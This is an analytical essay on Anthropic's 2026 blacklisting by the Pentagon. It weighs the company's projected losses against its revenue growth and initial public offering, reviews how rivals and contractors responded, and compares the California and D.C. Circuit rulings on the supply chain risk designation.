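The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. The Pentagon could have spent much less, but Anthropic also hoped to win further contracts. *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, a Reuters report in The Standard, lists the losses that three executives described to the court when Anthropic sued in March. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of its public-sector business, expected the company to lose more than $150 million a year from existing and anticipated Pentagon contracts. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, thought hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone might be at risk.

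The executives expected the rest of the blacklisting to cost far more.

| What Anthropic stood to lose | Amount | Why the customer would leave |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 Pentagon agreement | Up to $100 million a year | The Pentagon rejected the terms |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year | The Pentagon rejected the terms |
| All public-sector business | More than $500 million a year | Partly the terms, partly government orders |
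| A partner's project for the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million in expected sales | Government orders |
| Talks with financial institutions | About $180 million | Fear of the government |
| A paused contract | $15 million | Fear of the government |
| A financial technology firm's contract, cut by half | $5 million | Fear of the government |
| Revenue for 2026 across the whole company | "Multiple billions" | Mostly fear of the government |

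"Multiple billions" must mean at least $2 billion, which is 20 times the yearly ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. The ratio is smaller using Rao's own figure for Pentagon work, "hundreds of millions". If that meant $300 million, for instance, the ratio would be about seven. Either way, most of the threatened loss came from customers other than the Pentagon. Losing a year of the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most about 0.6 per cent of the $18 billion it then expected to earn in 2026, compared with 11 per cent for a loss of $2 billion.

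These figures show how much harsher the threat became once the government went beyond cancelling contracts, but they are forecasts, not actual losses, and the executives made them to persuade a judge to act quickly. The commercial deals they named add up to about $300 million, and more than half of that came from talks that might have resumed. The remaining billions depended on how customers would interpret Hegseth's post. Rao said he had adjusted for "how likely any given customer is to take a maximal reading".

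That forecast was never fully tested. On 26 March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's orders, which limited their immediate effects, but a second designation under a different law stayed in force.

### Why a warning costs more than a cancelled contract

A company that uses Claude and also works for the Pentagon has to weigh the extra value it gets from Claude over the next-best model (v) against the chance that the Pentagon will punish it for using Claude (p) multiplied by the value of its Pentagon business (B). It should drop Claude if pB is greater than v. Suppose a contractor has $1 billion of Pentagon business and Claude is worth $2 million more to it than a rival's model. It should then drop Claude if it sees more than a 0.2 per cent chance of punishment.

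Competition makes this worse for the vendor. When several models are nearly as good, a contractor loses little by switching, so even a vague threat is enough. The substitutes that let the Pentagon replace Claude also made it easy for everyone else to drop Claude. Critics who say the Pentagon should simply buy elsewhere are right that it can, but the availability of substitutes also makes a secondary boycott unusually powerful in this industry.

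Lockheed Martin had no known complaint about Claude, but it said it would follow the government's direction and look to other suppliers (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. A company with Microsoft's legal department can rely on a narrow reading of the designation, while a small contractor may find it cheaper to assume it applies broadly.

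The law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* warned that the government might tell contractors to break with Anthropic on "potentially even commercial work". It compared Hegseth's post to the ban on equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms maker, which applies to a contractor's private business as well as its federal work. Congress had written the Huawei ban into law, and Venable found no comparable basis for Hegseth's. Still, a contractor who ignored the post risked losing its Pentagon business if Venable's opinion proved wrong.

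The civilian agencies had even less choice. According to the District Court, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the day after Trump's order the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. Someone at the State Department told colleagues "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On 2 March the health department was still asking its staff to find out what depended on Claude and what might replace it. The court's account gives no sign that these agencies had objected to the limits on surveillance and weapons, and Anthropic said its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. Their departure is therefore weak evidence of how customers view usage restrictions.

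### New users and record growth

Anthropic told O'Brien and Toropin that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March. The app overtook ChatGPT and Gemini to become the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. The reporters attributed the surge to people who sided with the company's moral stance, though some of the newcomers had probably never heard of Claude before it was in the news every day.

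Most people who sign up for a chatbot never pay for it, but the contract was small enough that this may not matter much. At $20 a month, about 420,000 subscribers, or 6 per cent of the seven million people who signed up that week, would bring in $100 million a year. Public approval could therefore plausibly have replaced much of the lost contract, if the new subscribers stayed. It could not have made up for the larger threat, because replacing $2 billion would have taken more than eight million paying subscribers, which is more than everyone who signed up.

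Consumers also matter less to Anthropic than businesses, which provided about 80 per cent of its revenue in early 2026, according to Quartz. Business sales grew so fast that any loss is hard to see in the totals. In February, Anthropic reported run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, of $14 billion. It was $47 billion when the company filed a confidential draft prospectus for a share sale, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. By the end of July it was above $65 billion, according to a source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The latest figure, for 31 October, is about $81 billion, according to a company filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

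Anthropic said in February that its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. At exactly tenfold a year, it would have risen from $14 billion in February to between $65 billion and $79 billion by the end of October, depending on the starting day. The actual run rate was slightly higher. The company had also expected revenue of $18 billion for 2026, and it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. It was profitable on an adjusted basis.

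The blacklisting did not visibly slow Anthropic down, but it may still have cost the company a good deal, since sales might have grown even faster without it. The injunction removed much of the pressure on customers after four weeks. Demand for Claude was also straining Anthropic's supply of computing power, and a company that cannot serve everyone who wants its product loses little when one customer leaves. A vendor with spare capacity would have suffered more from the same treatment.

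The damage is even harder to measure because of a separate government action in June, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off for all customers to be sure of complying, and the department later lifted the restrictions. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed this episode alongside the Pentagon dispute in its prospectus and wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the February orders.

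Seven months after the orders, Anthropic still described the harm as something that "may" happen. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that the fight could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. But a prospectus is supposed to list everything that could go wrong, and Anthropic's has about 94 pages of risks, including the end of humanity, so the warning is weak evidence that customers had left.

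The blacklisting did not deter investors. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), about four times its value in February. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and had fallen to around $95 by mid-afternoon (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

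### What investors and other contractors feared

In March many people expected a much worse outcome. Quartz wrote that the designation could amount to "a corporate death sentence". Amodei called Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Venture capital firms with stakes in Anthropic lobbied their contacts in the Trump administration. Some investors blamed Amodei, and one called the dispute "an ego and diplomacy problem". But they recognised that giving in could drive away employees and customers who had come to Anthropic because of its principles.

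Their wider fear was that if Washington used its purchasing rules as a punishment, investors might begin to see American AI companies as carrying the same political risk as Chinese technology companies. Investors in Chinese technology companies demand a higher return because Beijing may suddenly act against one. Ball had made a similar prediction, and the record share sale is evidence against it. But by the time Anthropic raised most of this money, a court had suspended many of the orders. The sale shows that investors will fund a company that the government has tried and failed to ruin. They might have been less willing if the courts had not intervened.

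Anthropic will need the confidence of lenders and suppliers for years. EconoTimes reported that the company has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. A government threat that frightened them would matter more than the loss of the Pentagon contract, which is trivial compared with those sums.

Four trade associations told the federal appeals court in Washington that the harm went well beyond Anthropic. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". The designation covers anything a contractor uses to perform a contract. A company that had written part of its software with Claude could not tell whether it had to rebuild the product before selling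 it to the government. Its lawyers had to work this out from social media posts and shifting official statements.

The associations also predicted that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government business was worth the risk. This has not happened so far among the leading AI developers. Eight AI companies had agreements with the Pentagon within five weeks of the brief. The associations may be right about smaller firms, because compliance costs take up a larger share of their contracts, but they gave only examples of disruption and did not count the firms leaving. The associations' members sell to the government and would like it to have less power over them, so there is reason to want better evidence.

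The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, filed a brief that makes the same distinction as the competition argument. It accepted that the government may decline to contract with a company that can't meet its terms, but objected that officials had instead "blacklisted and boycotted the company across the government". It said this also hurt taxpayers by narrowing the choice of AI products for public services. The group argued that a government that picks a company to punish is giving up the system that put the United States ahead of China. American investment in AI came to $109.1 billion in 2024, nearly 12 times China's, and most American breakthroughs have come from private companies, while China relies on state investment and military-civil fusion.

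The group's prediction that the blacklisting would "likely cripple" Anthropic's ability to do business was wrong, at least in 2026. Its argument about the wider system does not depend on that prediction, since other companies might change their behaviour after seeing the threat. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) made this point about the June export restrictions, saying that OpenAI might now hesitate to release a model and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. He also thought Anthropic hurt itself most by fighting the federal government.

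### How rivals and their employees behaved

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work within hours of the blacklisting. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and OpenAI's, Altman, then quarrelled in public. In a note to staff, Amodei had called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and suggested the government was punishing Anthropic for not praising Trump. He apologised after the note leaked. Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike the people in power.

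More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness. They also said that the government's actions would discourage the people who best understand AI from discussing its dangers openly. They signed as individuals and argued against the commercial interest of their employers, which stood to gain from the blacklisting.

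Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees had already signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse the two uses Anthropic had refused. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got".

Both companies signed despite the letter. Employees can make a deal less attractive, since leading AI developers compete hard for researchers, and OpenAI did add to its surveillance terms after public criticism. But a single prominent resignation is a small loss compared with a place on the Pentagon's classified networks.

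### Whether competition erodes limits

The effect of competition on firms' limits on military use varied by market. In the market for military AI, one buyer sets the terms, and a firm that objects can expect a rival to accept them. All three companies that replaced Claude agreed to some version of the Pentagon's clause.

Anthropic has many customers outside the military, and its limits on military use do not hinder them. A bank can still use Claude to write software even if the Pentagon may not use it to control autonomous weapons. Some customers may even like the limits, as the sign-ups in March suggest. A vendor that gets only a small part of its revenue from the military, as Anthropic did, can therefore afford to restrict military use, while a specialist arms company could not.

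Anthropic could keep its limits and still prosper, but the limits no longer kept the Pentagon from doing anything. The Pentagon can use rival companies' models for whatever the law allows, subject in OpenAI's case to the company's filters. This outcome can satisfy someone who wanted Anthropic to stay true to its principles, but not someone who wanted to prevent mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

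Anthropic's growth is also poor evidence that the market rewards limits on military use. The company was already growing tenfold annually before most people had heard of the dispute, and businesses mainly buy a model because it does their work well. A weaker company with the same principles might have lost the contract and gained nothing. Testing whether customers pay for limits would require comparing companies with similar products but different policies, and there are too few leading AI developers to do that.

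Shareholders might also press a listed company to drop limits that cost it sales. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. New investors therefore cannot force Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms, though the founders could still decide to. A company that answered only to its shareholders would find it harder to turn down a large military contract.

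### The proposal that AI companies refuse together

In February, before the deadline expired, Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* proposed that the leading AI companies all refuse the government's demands, so that none could undercut another. It argued that because only a few companies have leading models, together they have leverage that none has alone. If they undercut Anthropic instead, it warned, every powerful customer would learn that pressure works, and nobody would believe the companies' safety promises again. It also stressed that once a model is on a secret network, its supplier has no practical way to check whether the military is staying within the law.

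The proposal was already unlikely to succeed when it appeared, because xAI had signed. A pact would be weak even if xAI had refused, because each company weighs the value of the contract against the harm that signing would do to its reputation and its relations with staff. A company that expects the harm to be greater will refuse without a pact, and one that values the contract more has a reason to break any pact it joins.

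A pact could still help a company that wants to refuse but fears being blacklisted like Anthropic. The Pentagon can blacklist one supplier out of four, but it can hardly blacklist all four and keep using leading American models. Refusing would therefore be much less risky for a company that trusted the others to refuse too. That trust is hard to build when each company knows what the others could gain by giving in.

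The companies would also face a legal problem, because agreements between competitors to withhold a product or sell it only on common terms are suspect under American antitrust law. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

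The subscribers have only alleged wrongdoing, and saying that a slowdown would be good is very different from promising to slow down. A pact to deny the Pentagon certain uses would be much more explicit, and the customer would be the federal government, whose Justice Department enforces the antitrust laws. Each company can still refuse on its own and publish its reasons, but the lawsuit shows that even public statements may bring a claim if rivals make similar ones. An antitrust waiver would help only if the government wanted the companies to agree, and this government was trying to remove the limits. Congress could restrict the two uses for every supplier at once, so the companies would not need an agreement.

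### Whether a military supplier has earned more than lost sales

Defenders of the blacklisting can reply that a military supplier differs from a shop that turns a customer away. Anthropic sought defence work, obtained a Top Secret clearance and let the armed forces come to depend on Claude. The company then refused to let them use Claude for everything the law allows. In a statement reported by O'Brien and Toropin, the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" and put soldiers at risk. Amodei answered that the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

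The figures give this reply some support. Losing the contract cost Anthropic at most about 0.6 per cent of its expected revenue for the year, and new subscribers may have made up much of that, while the Pentagon and its contractors spent months rebuilding software. A vendor that loses little money by refusing but imposes large costs on the military has too little reason to consider those costs, so lost sales alone may not be a large enough penalty.

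In this case the Pentagon, not Anthropic, asked to change the terms. A company would deserve harsher treatment, including damages and exclusion from critical work, if it waited until the military depended on it and then tightened its terms.

The punishment was also misdirected. Scaring a bank or financial technology firm away from Claude does not pay for rebuilding Maven or make any military system safer. The punishment does deter other vendors, but they may respond by keeping quiet about their limits or avoiding defence work, and neither would make them more dependable. A group of former defence and intelligence officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, told Congress that using this power against an American company for keeping such safeguards was "a category error".

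The Pentagon has better ways than blacklisting to make a vendor bear the consequences of refusing its terms. It can require every AI supplier to support a handover of six months or more, set in advance the damages a supplier owes for leaving early, and favor companies that accept its terms when awarding new contracts.

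## How two courts judged the designation

Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in two courts on 9 March 2026, because Hegseth had relied on two statutes and Congress had reserved challenges under one of them for a particular court. On 27 August a federal trial judge in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Differences in the statutes' wording explain part of the split. The judges also disagreed about why Hegseth acted and how far a court should defer to a defence secretary who invokes national security.

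### The two statutes

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2011 and applies only to the Pentagon. According to Lawfare, a website about national security law, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service got into classified military networks through malware on a USB drive. The law lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

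The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers information technology that federal agencies buy. A company can challenge an exclusion under it only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and must do so within 60 days. Anthropic therefore challenged that exclusion there. It challenged the designation under the 2011 law in the federal trial court in San Francisco, along with Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's secondary boycott.

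Both laws require the official to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The 2018 law also requires the agency to warn the supplier and hear its response before excluding it, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The 2011 law has no such step, but the secretary must tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work.

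The two definitions of supply chain risk are almost the same, and the few words that differ mattered a great deal:

| | 2011 law (§ 3252) | 2018 law (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
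| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology products and the data on them |

A company that openly tells its customer what it will not permit is hard to describe as an adversary subverting a system. The 2018 law's description, a person who manipulates how a product works, fits Anthropic better if "manipulate" just means "control". If the word implies trickery, as it often does in ordinary speech, that law does not fit Anthropic either.

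### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and her ruling lets it end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary lawful means. She ruled against the further measures that Trump and Hegseth took.

Michael's memo argued that Anthropic's terms gave the company an "operational veto" and that this met the 2011 definition. Lin held that the law concerns covert acts, such as planting malicious code, while Anthropic had stated its position openly. She wrote that a technology vendor does not become a potential adversary whenever it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The government's reading would let a defence secretary apply the label to any supplier he found too arrogant or too difficult to trust, which would make the limits Congress had set meaningless.

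Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Government lawyers said the dispute was over a contract term, not speech, and that Hegseth would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin answered that the Pentagon had worked under the restrictions for two years, and that no official had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael's memo listed the company's hostility "through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen.

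One of her arguments is weaker. The lawyers had said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, and Lin inferred that signing the contract would not have prevented the designation. But Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that he would designate Anthropic if it refused his terms, which implies that he would not have done so if it had agreed. Anthropic's refusal clearly mattered to him. The insults in his post and the breadth of the punishment are better evidence that its public criticism mattered too.

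American courts give the government more freedom to penalise the speech of its contractors than that of the general public, because the government, like any customer, needs its suppliers to do the work. The government asked for this more lenient test, but Lin held that it did not apply because Trump and Hegseth had gone further than a customer ending contracts. They had barred Anthropic from all federal work and ordered private companies not to deal with it. She reasoned that making a public example of one company deters others, which is a way of governing an industry rather than buying from it. She added that Anthropic would win even under the lenient test. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

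On due process, Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling issued nine days earlier. The Pentagon had listed Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, as a "Chinese military company", and the appeals court held that the Pentagon should first have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let the company reply. Lin saw no principled reason to treat Anthropic differently. A hearing could have changed the result, because Michael wrongly assumed in his memo that Anthropic could access a model the military had already installed, and the company could easily have corrected him.

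#### The secondary boycott and milder measures

The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Its lawyers argued that his post therefore had no legal effect and that the court had nothing to review. Lin rejected this argument because it would let an official escape review by exceeding his powers. She pointed out that the Pentagon could have enforced the boycott without any formal step, by giving no new contracts to companies that ignored it. Hegseth had never withdrawn the post, and in March the government's lawyers had declined to agree to an injunction against it.

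Hegseth had stated that less intrusive measures were not available, but Lin found no evidence that he had considered any. Hegseth sent six congressional committees identical letters that left out the discussion the law requires. Pentagon rules also call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

Instead of designating Anthropic, the Pentagon could have removed Claude through ordinary procurement, with the help Anthropic had offered. The government replied that this would not stop other contractors from using Claude in their military work. Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo, and that ordinary rules already restrict contractors from hiring a company the government has barred. Her second answer is incomplete because the rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial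 products, and some contractors buy Claude in that form. The rule also would not have applied until the Pentagon barred Anthropic through a separate procedure. So the government had identified a real difficulty, but Hegseth had not explained why only a designation could solve it.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority. Anthropic also claimed that agencies had no legal authority for their orders to stop using Claude. Lin ruled for five agencies on that claim, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, because those five had taken only provisional steps. She denied the government's request to delay her permanent injunction by a week because the government had obeyed her temporary one for five months without identifying any harm.

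### The April order in Washington

The D.C. Circuit first considered the case on 8 April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion while it prepared to rule. The three judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and left them for later. They decided the request by comparing the harm to each side, and none recorded a dissent.

The judges saw the harm to Anthropic as mainly financial. Amodei had said that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, since contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon. The judges also cited evidence that the refusal had brought in business, including a trade magazine's remark that the forgone $200 million might prove to be Silicon Valley's best marketing spend in years.

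The judges weighed this against the war with Iran. They said a suspension would make the military prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a major conflict. They described the choice as between financial harm to "a single private company" and having judges manage how, and through whom, the Pentagon obtained vital technology in wartime.

The argument is a serious one, because courts are poorly equipped to choose a military's software during a war. But the Pentagon had already chosen to keep Claude in use for up to six months. As Anthropic pointed out, the Pentagon was requiring the company to keep supplying the military while forbidding other contractors to use the same product. A suspension would not have brought an unfamiliar product into the war, though it might have slowed Claude's removal.

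The judges also asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, and the September ruling depended heavily on the answer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the oral argument in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, had doubts about the model. Katsas worried that it was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, criticised Hegseth's decision.

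### The September ruling

Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Rao joined. They began with the breadth of the 2018 definition. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association of technology companies, says the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither meaning requires a bad motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on an AI news site, but they held that the definition depends on what the company does, whatever its reasons.

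In the majority's account, Anthropic builds its values into Claude. It trains the model on a written constitution, which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, described as a set of principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei had written that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". The majority added that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once, and that the argument over the Venezuela raid had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when the military needed it.

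Anthropic replied that it had no remote off switch. The majority thought this missed the point, because the company shapes each new version in training and the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A vendor can therefore still decide what later versions will refuse to do, even if it cannot change the model already in use.

This is a better account of the risk than Michael's talk of a shutdown in the middle of an operation. It is also compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic could enforce its two limits only by contract. A usage policy does not stop an installed model from doing anything, but training influences which requests the model refuses. The reasoning is less convincing as a ground for singling out Anthropic, because the Pentagon can test each new model before installing it and every other AI developer also trains its models to refuse some requests.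 OpenAI runs the filters on its Pentagon service, so on the majority's definitions it is also a "person" who might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" a use, and it is treated differently from Anthropic only at the defence secretary's discretion.

On less intrusive measures, the majority held that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. The Pentagon received Claude largely through companies such as Palantir, so cancelling its own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed the model from everything it bought. The majority's reasoning addresses this problem, which Lin had treated too lightly. But if saving time and trouble is enough, an official can almost always justify the harshest measure, since a total ban is simpler to run than a partial one. Congress presumably expected officials to accept some inconvenience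 when it required them to look for milder measures.

Anthropic also complained that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice the 2018 law requires. The majority held that any error was harmless. The Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider, so the judges thought an earlier hearing would not have helped. That standard is hard for a supplier to meet, because an official who has already announced that a decision "is final", as Hegseth had on 27 February, is less likely to change his mind than one who has not yet decided.

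The majority also rejected the free speech claim. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but concluded that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson read the same definition and reached the opposite conclusion. She thought the words around "manipulate", which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", showed what kind of manipulation Congress meant. Drawing also on the law's history, she concluded that it deals with "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deceptive means, and does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

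She also objected to how the majority's reading treats risk. Under that reading, as CCIA quotes her, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. The Pentagon would need no evidence of what the supplier might do, because the contract itself would be sufficient proof.

Her most important point for the competition argument is that the company that replaces Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or, like Anthropic, "risk being designated a national security threat." If Henderson is right about the effect of the ruling, the replacement would bargain under threat, whereas opponents of pressure assume that a vendor who refuses loses only the sale and that the government then bargains with another company. Having several suppliers would then protect the Pentagon if one refused,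 but it would not protect the suppliers from government pressure.

The majority answered that the law still requires a national security reason and that courts still review it. How much this protects a supplier depends on how closely courts review that reason, and the majority gave what it called "more deference" to the Pentagon's assessments of national security.

### How far the rulings conflict

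The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition of the 2011 law. As a matter of what each law covers, both courts could be right. Together their rulings left the government's measures as follows:

| Measure | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic | California | Lin barred the agencies from carrying it out |
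| Hegseth's secondary boycott | California | Unlawful, and the government did not defend it |
| Designation under the 2011 law | California | Set aside |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | D.C. Circuit | Upheld |

The surviving exclusion is harsher than cancelling a contract but much milder than the boycott. It bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. Contractors can still use it in their work for other customers.

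The courts cannot both be right about Hegseth's motive. Lin found that he acted to punish public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that he acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The ultimatum fits the D.C. Circuit's finding, since it required Anthropic to sign, not to stop speaking publicly. But the refusal alone does not explain why officials would order civilian agencies to drop Claude or tell contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, the measure most closely connected to the contract.

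Just Security had identified a gap in the law behind this disagreement before either court gave its final ruling. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), which concerned a ban on travellers from several countries, the Supreme Court deferred to the president on national security. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it rejected the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason was contrived. Neither precedent settles what a court should do when an official gives a national security reason that looks contrived. The D.C. Circuit cited the travel case in April, and Lin relied on the census case. Just Security argued that courts should defer if the Pentagon judges Claude unfit for sensitive military work, but not if it uses a designation to punish a company for public advocacy.

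### The two arguments in court

Rivalry with China played little part in either court's reasoning. Lin mentioned a Chinese company, Hesai, only because its case helped her decide what procedure Anthropic deserved. The D.C. Circuit's April order depended on the war already under way against Iran. The judges quoted the demand in Hegseth's January memorandum for models free of usage restrictions as evidence of what the Pentagon considered essential. They did not examine the memorandum's claims about rivals and speed, or ask whether Anthropic's limits had slowed anything down.

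Competition with China has no foreseeable end, so it could also justify deference for decades, whereas a court that defers because soldiers are fighting can reconsider when the fighting stops. The September majority needed neither argument because it relied on a general deference to the Pentagon on national security, which applies in peacetime and would apply even if the United States had no serious rival.

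The competition argument had more influence, though no judge counted the suppliers or compared their models. Lin recorded Hegseth's remark about having many other vendors, and her reasoning on milder measures follows the usual argument that a customer who can leave a vendor has no need to punish it. But most of her ruling would stand even if Claude had no substitute, because Hegseth would still have lacked the power to order a boycott and the government would still have been wrong to retaliate against speech.

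In April the D.C. Circuit used competition between AI firms in the Pentagon's favour. The judges treated Anthropic's commercial success as a reason to think it could bear its losses. They also spoke of the Pentagon's interest in deciding "through whom" it obtained AI, and so assumed that it had other suppliers to choose from. If Claude had been irreplaceable, excluding it might have endangered the war effort that the judges were trying not to disturb.

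### The outside supporters

The D.C. Circuit docket shows that the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a brief for Anthropic. Dean Ball and ChinaTalk were among those who joined it. Ball had advised the Pentagon simply to cancel the contract. His position shows that someone can back Anthropic in this case and still want the Pentagon to keep a great deal of power. Lin's ruling gives people with this view nearly everything they want, because it allows the Pentagon to drop any vendor for insisting on limits but not to turn the rest of the economy against that vendor.

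The America First Policy Institute criticised that ruling the next day. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there who had filed a brief for the government in his own name, conceded that Lin was right to say national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But the institute argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". The September majority later raised much the same concern.

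Thayer's concessions bring the institute's position fairly close to Ball's. Both accept that a company may refuse the Pentagon's terms and that the Pentagon may then stop buying from it. They disagree about whether the Pentagon may also remove the company from its contractors' products by calling it a security risk. Congress could settle this by giving the Pentagon an explicit power to exclude a vendor's products from defence contracts over a disagreement about terms, with notice and a hearing. The Pentagon could then exclude the company without giving it a label that Congress designed for saboteurs.

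### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which would replace the panel's decision with one by a larger group of judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses the majority of giving the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's. It warns that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

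On 20 November, while the petition was still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, but a divided panel and a new reading of a statute make a rehearing more likely than usual.

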